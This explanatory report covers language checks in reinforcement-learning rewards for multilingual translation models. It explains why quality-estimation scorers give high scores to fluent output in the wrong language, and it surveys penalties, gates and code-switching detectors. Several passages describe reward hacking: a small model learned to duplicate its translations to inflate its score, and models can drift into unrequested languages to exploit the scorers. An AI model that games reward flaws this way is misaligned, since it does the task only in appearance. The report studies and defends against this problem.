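# Language checks in the reward for multilingual models, and why quality scores miss wrong-language output

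## Translation scores, reward training and language detection: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The model writes several answers, a program gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to teach models to translate and to reason in many languages. In both cases the reward often depends on the quality of the answer but not on its language, so a model can drift into a language nobody requested without losing any reward. The usual remedy is to run a language detector, a classifier that identifies the language of a text, on each answer and include the result in the reward.

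*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of high quality scores for output in the wrong language. The task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and its aim of keeping athletes safe into Chinese. The output was fluent Korean with the meaning intact. It scored 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET, a widely used scoring model, and −2.36 on another, MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Chinese output that added material not in the English scored only 81.06 on xCOMET, but slightly better than the Korean on MetricX, at −2.05.

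### How human ratings become a score

These scorers are based on human judgments. WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, runs competitions between translation systems and collects ratings of the entries. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes the rating methods. In direct assessment, a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, a professional translator marks every faulty stretch of text and grades its severity. To turn the marks into a score, xCOMET's developers count 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, cap the total *e* at 25, and compute (25 − *e*)/25. A translation with one major and two minor errors has 7 error points and scores 0.72.

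MQM ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had them for four language pairs in *MetricX-24*, compared with nearly 50 for direct assessment.

Training a scorer on human ratings is a regression problem. In *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), a pretrained multilingual language model takes the translation and its source sentence as one joined input. A small network on top converts the model's output to a single score, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the human rating. The team trained first on 657,000 rated translations from 24 language pairs, with human translations as an extra input, and then on further ratings with only the source and the translation as input.

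The finished CometKiwi model is a quality estimation (QE) model, which scores a translation using only the source and the translation, without a human reference. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human translation. COMET, the older relative of CometKiwi, takes the source, translation and reference, according to the model card for Unbabel's *wmt22 comet da*. Google's BLEURT takes only the reference and the translation, as *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes. xCOMET and MetricX-24 work with or without a reference.

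| Scorer | Input besides the translation | Scale | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | source and reference | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| CometKiwi | source | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | 0 to 25, or −25 to 0 with the sign reversed | 0 |
| BLEURT-20 | reference | roughly 0 to 1 | 1 |
| spBLEU | reference | 0 to 100 | 100 |

Papers often multiply the 0-to-1 scores by 100, which is why the Korean sentence scored 97.90. MetricX-24 predicts an error total, so a lower number is better. Liu and colleagues reverse the sign because a reward has to rise with quality, and this report uses their −25 to 0 scale from here on. BLEURT-20 scores sometimes fall below 0 or rise above 1, according to Google's notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

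The same point difference means different things on different metrics. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) worked out how far one translation system must lead another before human raters would agree with the ranking 80% of the time. The lead was 2.46 points for spBLEU, 1.24 for the largest xCOMET and 0.53 for CometKiwi, with the neural scores on a 100-point scale. A one-point gain is therefore weak evidence that a system is better on spBLEU and fairly strong evidence on CometKiwi, at least for ordinary translations in the right language.

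The sample input on CometKiwi's model card, *wmt22 cometkiwi da*, has fields for the source and the translation but none for the language the user wanted. A reference translation indicates that language indirectly, because the human translator wrote in it, but Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that COMET has no explicit way to enforce the requested language.

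### Why overlap scores fall when the language is wrong

BLEU, an older score that was the default in machine translation for many years, counts how many short runs of words an output shares with a reference translation, without using a trained neural model. The score depends on how the software splits text into words, which is awkward for languages such as Burmese and Khmer that do not put spaces between words.

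Goyal and colleagues solved this in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021). They trained a single tokenizer, a program that splits text into word pieces, on text from 101 languages, with a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces. BLEU computed over those pieces is called spBLEU. Their benchmark, FLORES-101, consists of 3,001 sentences that professionals translated into all 101 languages, so every sentence has a reference translation in each language.

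A Korean sentence scored against a Chinese reference gets a spBLEU score near zero, however good the Korean is, because the two have almost no word pieces in common, perhaps the letters "USOC" and little else. spBLEU was not designed as a language check, but it works as one here because it counts matching word pieces. Zouhar and colleagues note that this effect is most reliable when the two languages use different scripts. A Slovak answer to a request for Polish can match a few more word pieces in the reference.

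The same literalness is why the field moved on from overlap scores. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* explains that these scores are higher for outputs that resemble the reference on the surface and lower for good paraphrases. Kocmi and colleagues found that a 2-point BLEU lead matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. Comparing one model before and after training is closer to the first case, so spBLEU is useful as a second measure in training experiments, even though it assesses style poorly.

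### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning for translation, each step starts with a prompt, such as a request to translate an English sentence into Chinese. The model samples several answers, and a scorer assigns each one a reward. A training update based on these rewards then raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Liu and colleagues use, decides which answers go up by comparing them with each other. For a group of *G* answers to one prompt with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *k* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

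$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In an invented example, one Korean answer has a MetricX reward of −2 and three Chinese answers have rewards of −3, −3 and −4. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the Korean answer has an advantage of +1.41, the two Chinese answers with −3 have 0, and the last has −1.41. Because the advantage depends only on how a reward compares with the others in its group, the update pushes the model toward Korean even though all four rewards are close together and the Chinese answers may be usable.

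Two mechanisms limit how far a single update can move the model. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the answer's new and old probability, and it removes further incentive once that ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction. Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt and set the limits on this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. They also subtract a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both mechanisms slow the model's changes without altering their direction, so the effects of a flaw in the reward can still accumulate over many steps.

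Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises because the model exploits the reward's flaws, not because it does the task better. Liu and colleagues found a case with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with only a QE score as its reward. The model came to write every translation twice, which the larger models the team trained did not do. MetricX and xCOMET can also work with a reference, which developers append to the same input, and the second copy apparently functioned as a reference. Answering in the wrong language is a similar hack, but it is less conspicuous because each sentence looks fine in isolation.

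Rewards for reasoning models have a related gap. They usually come from checking the final answer to a mathematics or science problem, so a correct answer gets the same reward whatever language the working is in.

### Why low-resource languages depend on quality estimation

A developer with plenty of reference translations could put an overlap score in the reward, which would also serve as a rough language check. Most languages lack them. The FLORES-101 team counted the sentence pairs with English in OPUS, a public collection of translated text, and found 289 million for French but about 5,000 for Oriya, a language of eastern India. OPUS also held 2.47 million Oriya sentences without translations. Ganda, spoken in Uganda, had 14,400 pairs and 537,000 sentences without translations. The translation model the team tested averaged 27.32 spBLEU between languages with abundant data and 1.60 between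 those with the least.

Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage because the model writes the translations itself and the developer needs only sentences to translate. Liu and colleagues trained on 254,000 news sentences in 22 source languages, 250 for each of 1,016 translation directions, without any human translations. Without references, spBLEU and all other reference-based metrics are unavailable, which leaves only QE. Unlike QE, those metrics would have detected a wrong language almost automatically.

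Developers otherwise have good reason to trust QE. By 2024 it agreed with human ratings as closely as reference-based metrics did, according to *QE-EBM* (2024). In the comparison in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the largest CometKiwi ranked first or second on all five measures. But this kind of agreement is measured on translations submitted by competing systems, nearly all of which are attempts in the requested language. QE's value for the rarest languages is also less certain. MetricX-24 is built on a language model pretrained on 101 languages, but its human ratings cover only about 50 language pairs, so its accuracy for many languages depends on transfer from others.

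*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) used quality estimation (QE) as a reward and added a penalty whenever a language detector found the output in the wrong language.

### What a language detector does

A language detector takes a text and returns a language label, usually with a probability. Many detectors, including GlotLID, follow the fastText design, which is small and fast enough to run on every sampled answer. They break the text into words and short letter sequences, look up a learned vector for each piece, and average the vectors. A simple classifier then uses the average to give each language on its list a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The sequence "ção", for example, makes Portuguese more likely. GlotLID's list has more than 1,600 languages. For a reward, developers often keep only whether the top label matches the requested language.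 The share of outputs that pass this check is the language consistency rate. The check can be wrong, because short texts and closely related languages are harder to label.

Language checks are also used on human translations. The FLORES-101 team ran language identification on the translations it commissioned from professional translators, and also checked them for copies of the source.

In the strict sense, wrong-language output is a whole answer in a language other than the one requested. Translation papers call this off-target output. Besides Korean instead of Chinese, Liu and colleagues show Portuguese instead of Spanish, Slovak instead of Polish, and Italian instead of German. A detector catches these cases if it can tell the two languages apart.

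Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages within one text, is harder to detect. A Chinese sentence with three English words in it is still mostly Chinese, so a detector that returns one label for the whole text may well label it Chinese and miss the English. Liu and colleagues found GlotLID unreliable on such outputs and added MaskLID, a tool that identifies the parts of a text in a second language. They needed this check because their reward included a bonus for matching each source word to a word in the output, and a word copied from the source is an easy match.

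A model can also skip the translation and return the source sentence, either word for word or paraphrased in the same language. This preserves the meaning, so a QE model can rate the output very highly. A language detector should flag it because it is not in the requested language. Copying is sometimes correct, though, because a line made up mostly of names hardly changes in translation between languages with the same script. For four of their source languages, Liu and colleagues dropped training sentences in which names made up more than 60% of the text.

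## Why quality scores miss the wrong language, and tests that show it

A QE model takes only the source sentence and the output as input, so the requested language cannot affect its score. The Korean sentence about USA Gymnastics gets the same score whether the user asked for Korean or Chinese. A human rater would give it a high mark if the user asked for Korean and a very low mark if the user asked for Chinese, so the model's score is wrong for at least one of the requests.

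More training data does not solve this. Call the requested language *t* and the human rating *q*(*s*, *o*, *t*). Juraska and colleagues train MetricX-24, like CometKiwi, to reduce the squared error against human ratings. The best such a model can do is to return the average rating for an output, weighted by how often each request goes with that output in the training data:

$$f^*(s,o)=\sum_t P(t\mid s,o)\,q(s,o,t)$$

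Suppose that 99 of every 100 Korean outputs in the data answered a request for Korean and earned 0.95, while one answered a request for Chinese and earned 0. If the model doesn't receive the requested language as an input, the best score it can give a Korean output is 0.94. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best score would be about 0.48, which is far too low if the user wanted Korean and far too high if the user wanted Chinese. Adding wrong-language examples therefore only helps if the model also receives the requested language.

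Zouhar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about CometKiwi, but they slightly overstate it when they call the metric "inherently incapable of distinguishing output languages". The pretrained language model inside CometKiwi can probably distinguish Korean from Chinese, but CometKiwi isn't given the requested language, so it can't check the output against it.

The argument has two exceptions. A scorer built only for English to Chinese could learn that good outputs are in Chinese, although CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each handle many languages with a single model. A model could also, in principle, catch outputs that stay in the source language from the source and output alone, because an English paraphrase of an English sentence is a failed translation into any other language. The missing input therefore cannot explain an example from Liu and colleagues, in which an English paraphrase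 produced for a Chinese request scored −0.66 on MetricX, where 0 is perfect.

### Shared vectors and one-sided training data

Quality scores may miss the wrong language partly because of how neural scorers represent text. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe how COMET computes its score. A pretrained multilingual model turns the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. COMET then combines the three vectors and passes the result to a final layer that outputs the score.

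This comparison works only if a sentence and its translation have similar vectors. But if an English sentence's vector is close to those of both its Chinese and Korean translations, the Chinese and Korean vectors are also close to each other. A score computed from these vectors will therefore change little when the Korean translation replaces the Chinese one, which makes it hard to tell from the score which language the output is in.

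The evidence for this cause is indirect. Liu and colleagues write that a second tool, which matches source words to output words by the similarity of their vectors, also does not distinguish between languages. They expected that a model could exploit both scores by answering in an unintended language. This fits the explanation, but it does not show how close the vectors are inside CometKiwi or MetricX.

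There is better evidence for a gap in the training data. Zouhar and colleagues describe this data as "usually valid machine translations", so a scorer trained on it has few examples from which to learn to penalize an answer in the wrong language.

Juraska and colleagues showed that gaps of this kind matter for other errors. They paired good translations with damaged ones and counted how often MetricX-24, used with a reference, scored the good one higher. A version whose final training stage used only professional ratings did so for 51% of pairs when the damaged translation was empty, 81% when it was fluent but unrelated, and 69% when it was missing text. After the team added a small number of artificial examples of these errors to the training data, the figures rose to 94%, 99% and 96%. They did not test wrong-language output this way, so applying their result to language is an inference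 from similar failures.

### Swapping one language for another

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) included wrong-language output in ACES, a set of test cases for translation metrics. According to *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), ACES covers 68 kinds of error across many language pairs, and its developers noted particular problems with wrong-language text for metrics that work without a reference. ACES is a contrastive test, which checks only whether a metric scores a good translation above a bad one. Its results suggested that COMET was not robust to a change of language, but they do not show how much the change lowers the score.

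Zouhar and colleagues measured this in 2024. The WMT 2023 test set has the same 2,075 English passages for translation into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The team swapped one translation system's (Online-A's) outputs between the three languages, so that COMET scored, for example, a Ukrainian output against an English source and a Russian reference. For comparison, they also scored empty lines and fluent human-written sentences that were in the requested language but unrelated to the source. The scores below are averages on COMET's scale from 0 to 1.

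| Requested language | Correct output | Same content in the wrong language | Unrelated fluent sentence | Empty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | Ukrainian 0.797, Chinese 0.536 | 0.463 | 0.316 |
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | Russian 0.807, Chinese 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.329 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | Russian 0.655, Ukrainian 0.644 | 0.435 | 0.391 |

In all six swaps, output with the right meaning in the wrong language scored higher than an unrelated sentence in the requested language. The drop from the correct output's score varied widely. On a scale where the unrelated sentence is 0% and the correct output is 100%, Ukrainian output scored 86% when the request was for Russian, and Russian output scored 93% when the request was for Ukrainian. Russian and Ukrainian output scored about 50% when the request was for Chinese, and Chinese output scored 19% when the request was for Russian or Ukrainian.

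The reference had some effect, since every swap lowered the average. But COMET does not require the output to be in the reference's language. A Ukrainian output also resembles a Russian reference in form as well as meaning, because the two languages share most letters and many words.

The score seems to depend on which language the output is in, as well as on how similar the output and reference languages are. Russian output kept much more of its score against a Chinese reference than Chinese output did against a Russian one. Similarity can't explain that difference, because it is the same in both directions.

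Related languages are the worst case because no fixed score cutoff would separate wrong-language output from correct translations. Russian output for a Ukrainian request averaged 0.807, slightly more than the 0.803 that Online-A's genuine translations from Chinese into English received. In GRPO training, the average gap of 0.025 between Russian and correct Ukrainian could easily be smaller than the gap between a good and a mediocre answer in the same group. A careful answer in Russian could then outscore a clumsy one in Ukrainian. The published averages do not show how often this happens with individual sentences.

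Mistakes of this kind also occur in ordinary use. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that prompts with many errors lowered the share of answers in the requested language for every model and language pair in the experiment. The paper notes that COMET may still give such failures a high score, for example when a model outputs Russian instead of the requested Ukrainian.

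Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of the swap test because it does not use a reference, so their results do not show how a QE model would score the same outputs. A QE model's scores should be at least as unreliable, because the source would be the same and there would be no reference to tie the score to the requested language.

### Individual outputs scored without a reference

The examples in Liu and colleagues fill part of that gap because they come from MetricX running as a QE model. Besides the Korean sentence, the paper gives four cases of wrong-language output. It pairs each with a flawed output in the requested language that adds material not in the source. Three cases also include a paraphrase in the source language. All scores are on a scale from −25 to 0.

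| Request | Wrong-language output | Requested language, with added material | Paraphrase in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, gymnastics | Korean, −2.36 | −2.05 | −3.08 |
| English to Spanish, tuberculosis | Portuguese, −1.85 | −3.11 | not shown |
| English to Polish, dinosaur feathers | Slovak, −3.52 | −3.17 | not shown |
| English to Chinese, doorbell company | Japanese, −3.59 | −3.70 | −0.66 |
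| French to German, workplace rules | Italian, −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.37 |

The wrong-language output scored higher than the flawed one in two of the five cases, Portuguese and Japanese. In the other three, it scored 0.06 to 0.35 points lower on a 25-point scale. These differences are tiny, considering that one output is in a language the user did not want and may not be able to read.

The paper does not give a score for a correct translation of any of these sentences, so the examples cannot show that MetricX ranks wrong-language output above good output. But even a perfect Chinese translation could score only 2.10 points higher than the Korean sentence on xCOMET, where the Korean scored 97.90 out of 100, and only 2.36 points higher on MetricX. A perfect translation could score at most 0.35 points higher than the Italian sentence on MetricX.

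The team chose these cases to illustrate failures it saw while training models on such scores, so they are not a random sample. They show that a QE model can give near-perfect scores to whole sentences in the wrong language, including distant languages with a different script. The swap test covers thousands of sentences, but only for a metric that was given a reference translation.

In the doorbell example, the most puzzling one, the English paraphrase scored almost three points higher than the Japanese translation and three points higher than the flawed Chinese one. This makes sense if MetricX relies mainly on vector similarity, because a paraphrase's vector is probably closer to the source's than any translation's is. However, the gymnastics and workplace examples do not show the same advantage, so paraphrases do not reliably outscore translations.

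### Entirely wrong and partly wrong output

Knowles and colleagues ran a small test of newer scorers at WMT 2025, using 18 Japanese passages to be translated into Chinese. For each passage, the scorers rated one version entirely in English and another that mixed English and Chinese. One of the researchers wrote the mixed version by hand to keep the full meaning. The table shows how often each version scored higher.

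| Scorer | What it works from besides the output | Mixed text higher | English higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | source | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | source, with word probabilities from a language model | 1 | 17 |
| MetricX-25 | source, reference and names of both languages | 2 | 16 |
| Polycand-2 | source and two other translations | 17 | 1 |
| mr7.2.1 | source, with a prompted language model | 18 | 0 |

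Neither of the two COMET-style scorers in the table, CometKiwi and Polycand-2, uses a reference translation, but Polycand-2 receives two translations of the same passage from other systems. These are presumably in Chinese, so they indirectly indicate the requested language, as a reference would. Polycand-2 favored the mixed text in 17 cases and CometKiwi in one. The missing-input argument predicts this difference, although the two scorers differ in other ways as well.

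The test has a few weaknesses. It includes no correct Chinese translation, and Knowles and colleagues say that how a metric should score mixed text remains an open question. The English passages were the originals from which translators had produced the Japanese and Chinese versions, so they read naturally, while the mixed text did not. A scorer that rewards fluency would favor the English for that reason alone. All the older reference-based metrics always ranked the mixed text higher, but the researchers had built it partly from the reference, which gave it an automatic advantage.

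CometKiwi, UvA-MT and MetricX-25 also had trouble ranking very poor translation systems in another part of the study. UvA-MT rated a system that produced almost pure nonsense about as highly as the best WMT entries. That the same scorers had trouble in both parts suggests a broader weakness with outputs unlike those normally submitted to WMT. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, because a model in training can produce outputs that no competition entry would contain.

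### Attempts to repair the scorer

Developers have tried to fix known weaknesses by training scorers on artificial examples of the errors they miss, but an early attempt had mixed results. Amrhein and Sennrich found in 2022 that COMET did not penalize wrong numbers and names enough. They tested this by having a translation model produce 100 translations of each sentence and using COMET to pick the one most similar to the rest. Errors that COMET failed to penalize appeared more often in the chosen translations.

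They retrained COMET on artificial errors and repeated the test. For English to German, the score for matching numbers rose from 89.14 to 90.17 out of 100, compared with 93.46 for human translations. The score for names rose from 54.17 to 60.48, compared with 70.03 for ordinary decoding without COMET. In both cases, retraining closed less than half of the gap.

Later scorers also use artificial examples, but the documented ones do not cover output in the wrong language. Guerreiro and colleagues added artificial "hallucinations" to xCOMET's training data, such as an unrelated English sentence presented as the translation of a German headline. This example trains the model to penalize the wrong meaning in the right language, while the error at issue here is the right meaning in the wrong language.

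For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues created seven kinds of artificial example:

- empty output
- random words
- fluent but unrelated sentences
- missing text
- duplicated text
- missing final punctuation
- perfect matches with the reference, as positive examples

The random words and unrelated sentences came from texts in the requested language. The model learns nothing about answers in another language from any of the seven kinds.

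In the final training stage, the team added one artificial example of each of the other errors for every 5,000 ordinary examples. This was enough to improve the results for all of them except missing punctuation, which suggests that wrong-language examples might work well too.

A scorer that does well on artificial tests can still fail in reinforcement learning. With a reference, MetricX-24 scored a duplicated translation below the original in 99% of test pairs. Yet when MetricX was the reward for the tiny Qwen model in Liu and colleagues, the model learned to exploit it by duplicating translations. MetricX was running without a reference in that case. Also, a line meaning "Chinese translation" separates the two copies in the published example, while the artificial duplicates had only a space between them. Either difference could explain why MetricX missed the duplication. A scorer trained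 on artificial wrong-language examples could also miss some real cases, such as answers that switch language halfway through.

Its successor, MetricX-25, does receive the names of the source and target languages. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, put these names before the texts, so a label such as "English (United Kingdom) translation:" precedes the output. The labels are meant to help the model recognize when it is right to leave text untranslated and score translations between dialects of one language, rather than to detect output in the wrong language.

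MetricX-25 still scored English above mixed text in 16 of 18 cases in the WMT test, even though its input included a label for Chinese and a Chinese reference. A likely reason is its training data. Juraska and colleagues reused artificial examples from MetricX-24, none of which are in the wrong language. If the label almost always matches the output language during training, the model doesn't learn to use the label as a language check.

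A scorer therefore seems to need both the requested language as an input and examples in which the output is in a different language. A developer could easily make such examples by taking a good Korean translation, labeling the request as Chinese and assigning the worst score. Neither version of MetricX includes this step, so it is still unknown whether it would work.

### Language models as judges

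A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to score translations, and the prompt can easily name the requested language. Liu and colleagues prompt Gemini 3 Flash to give a score from 0 to 100 to a translation "from" one named language "to" another, and they label both the reference and the output with the name of the requested language.

Before averaging the judge's scores, the team ran a language detector and gave the minimum score to every output in the wrong language. That is sensible for comparing translation models, but it means the results don't show whether the judge would have scored those outputs low without the detector.

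The WMT 2025 test gives the only direct result here. The prompted judge mr7.2.1, which runs on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ranked the mixed text above the English in all 18 cases without a reference. UvA-MT, which computes its score from the probabilities a smaller Gemma 3 model assigns to each word, ranked the English above the mixed text in 17 cases. The difference in method may explain these results better than the difference in model size, because fluent English has high probability whatever language the user requested.

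This is encouraging for prompted judges, but 18 passages in one language pair are limited evidence. The wrong language was also English, which is easy to tell from Chinese, and Knowles and colleagues point out that the task may be harder for similar languages. mr7.2.1 also gave some empty outputs a score in the top half of its range. Neither paper compares the same judge with and without the name of the requested language, which would be the clearest test of whether naming it helps.

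### Scores that change with the language of the text

Scorers can also give the same content a higher score in one language than in another, which can raise the reward for wrong-language output. Zouhar and colleagues traced part of this effect in COMET to its training data. Average human ratings at WMT range from 0.51 for German-to-Czech translation to 0.91 for Hindi-to-Bengali, partly because the competing systems differ in quality between pairs.

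To test whether COMET learns such differences, the team retrained it after removing some of the ratings for English to Chinese. Removing the lowest quarter raised the average score for a fixed set of Chinese translations from 0.770 to 0.789, and removing the highest quarter lowered it to 0.751. Since the translations were fixed, the changes came only from the training ratings.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) compares metrics across language directions by inserting controlled errors into reference translations. It found that two QE models, the 2022 and 2023 versions of CometKiwi, had more similar score ranges across directions than other metrics, although the 2023 version still showed clear differences for some directions. QE models are therefore not necessarily the least consistent metrics across directions.

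The effect also appears in scorers for general chatbot answers. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models (models trained to score answers for reinforcement learning). They used questions and answers that professionals had translated into 22 languages besides English, so the content was the same in all 23.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. English had the lowest average reward-model score. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web pages and its average reward. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Both are now old models, so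 the effect may be larger or smaller in current judges.

One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, scored 23% of the English answers in the safety tests above a set cutoff, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian answers above the same cutoff. It scored one poor answer to a question about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

Standard tests of reward models miss this because they only check whether the better of two answers in the same language gets the higher score. The Skywork model scored the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Adding the same amount to every Ukrainian score would leave these figures unchanged.

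GRPO has a similar property because it compares answers only within a group. If all the answers are in one language, a fixed bonus for that language cancels out of the advantage. The bonus affects training only once the model produces answers in more than one language in the same group, and then it pushes the model toward the language with the larger bonus.

Zhou and colleagues warn that models might learn to earn higher rewards by changing language, but they did not train a model to test this. In their data, each answer was in the same language as its question. A Ukrainian answer to an English question might score differently from a Ukrainian answer to a Ukrainian question. The prompted judges also received instructions in the language being tested, which could account for part of the difference, although the reward models had no such instructions.

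The researchers suspected that scorers give higher scores to text they are less certain about. Scores tended to be higher for answers that were less predictable to the underlying language model. But the language of the answer still predicted the score after they accounted for predictability, so uncertainty explains only part of the effect.

Because quality scorers are still unreliable at detecting the wrong language, researchers often check the language separately. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector and setting the COMET score to 0 for any output in an unexpected language, with an overlap score such as BLEU as a second check. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, compared automatic measures with human judgments for four language pairs and found that the measures using language identification detected wrong-language text.

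An audit of translated test questions shows why a separate language check is useful even alongside several quality measures. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) looked for errors in meaning using CometKiwi, vector similarity, translation back into English and a language-model judge. It used CometKiwi only to rank translations within a language, because the scores are not comparable between languages. A language detector found 274 items, 1.2% of those audited, where the text to be tested was still in English. All of them had already passed the automatic checks on the translation's structure.

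## Ways to build a language check into a reward

A language detector labels an output, but the developer must decide how that label changes the reward. Developers have subtracted a penalty, replaced the reward with a fixed minimum, added a bonus, or scaled the reward by how well the text matches the requested language. These options differ in how strongly they push the model toward the requested language and how much they still reward quality.

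### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest language term subtracts an amount *P* from the reward of any wrong-language output. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* uses this form and applies the same penalty to outputs of implausible length:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U]\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{lang}(y)\neq t\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

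Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the QE score of output *y* for source *x*, and *t* is the requested language. |*y*|/|*x*| is the ratio of output length to source length, and *L* and *U* are the limits of its acceptable range. He et al. treat repetition as a length error and copying the source as a language error.

They added the checks after finding that a QE model could score translations with these errors higher than a good one. For a Chinese sentence about drinking Red Label whisky, the correct English translation scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and an English one padded with advice on responsible drinking scored 5.60. To rank below the correct translation, the German output would need a penalty of more than 1.74 points, and the padded output more than 2.76.

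He and colleagues avoided choosing a number by making the penalty infinite. Their training algorithm, RAFT, samples eight translations of each sentence, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. Only first place matters, so any penalty large enough to keep an output out of first place has the same effect. (The paper prints *P* as −∞. This must be a sign slip, because subtracting it would give wrong-language outputs an infinitely high reward.)

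An infinite penalty would not work in GRPO, which uses the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards. RAFT, as published, keeps one translation from every group. If all eight translations in a group receive the penalty, it would still train the model on one of them unless the software discards the group.

*FEVO* (2025), which trains models for financial reasoning, uses a small penalty. A correct answer earns 2.0, an incorrect answer in the right format earns −1.5, and any answer in the wrong format earns −2.0. The reward drops by 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English makes up a minimum share of the text. A correct answer that mixes languages too much still earns 1.5, far more than an incorrect answer written entirely in Chinese. The rule discourages mixing languages but does not stop the model from switching to English, because it accepts an English answer to a Chinese question.

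### The WALAR gate

A gate replaces the whole reward with the minimum when the language is wrong. Liu and colleagues use one in WALAR, the translation training method they introduce in *Mending the Holes*:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\mathrm{qe}}(x,y)+20\, r_{\mathrm{wa}}(x,y') & \text{if the language is right}\end{cases}$$

The first part, *r*_qe, is the MetricX score, which ranges from −25 to 0. The second, *r*_wa, measures how many words in the source and the output match. *y*′ is the output with any words in a second language removed. Since neither part can take the reward below −25, a wrong-language output can never score higher than one in the right language.

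The word-alignment score targets added and missing text, which a gate cannot catch. The embedding model BGE-M3 gives every word in the source and output sentences a vector that represents its meaning in context. For each source word, the software multiplies its vector by the vector of every output word and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then repeats the calculation from the output words to the source words. Two words form a pair if their share exceeds 0.001 in both directions.

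With *W* pairs, *m* source words and *n* output words, precision is *W*/*n* and recall is *W*/*m*. The alignment score is their F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either one is low, and it simplifies to:

$$r_{\mathrm{wa}}=\frac{2W}{m+n}$$

Suppose a source has 10 words, its translation has 8, and 7 word pairs match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If the model adds 8 words that match nothing in the source, the score falls to 14/26, or 0.54, which lowers the reward by 4.8 points.

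Liu and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 25 for the alignment score and chose 20, which gave the highest spBLEU on their validation data. The score requires text split into words, so they dropped target languages written without spaces from training, except Chinese, which they split with a word segmentation program.

### Removing copied words

WALAR runs the code-switching tool MaskLID before it counts the pairs, so that copied words do not raise the alignment score. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, describe the procedure:

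1. The detector labels the whole text with its main language.
2. For each word, the detector's internal scores give a ranking of languages. MaskLID hides the word if the main language is among its top three.
3. If at least about 20 bytes of text remain (roughly 20 letters in English), the detector labels what is left. This label is the second language.
4. The process repeats up to a set number of rounds, which was two in the researchers' tests.

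In one example, a long Turkish passage ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". The detector OpenLID ranked Turkish first and English 15th, behind several languages related to Turkish. After MaskLID hid the Turkish words, OpenLID labeled the rest as English with a probability of 0.9999.

The top-three rule prevents some false alarms. As *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) explains, a detector may score some words in an ordinary German sentence as more Dutch than German. MaskLID still hides these words if German ranks second or third for them. The rule probably also hides genuine Dutch words in a German sentence, which makes mixtures of related languages hard to find.

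MaskLID also handles short insertions poorly because of the 20-byte limit. For example, it labels a Turkish sentence containing the English word "status" as purely Turkish. In a test on 333 sentences that mixed Turkish and English, GlotLID identified exactly those two languages in 4 sentences without MaskLID and in 91 with it, which is still less than a third.

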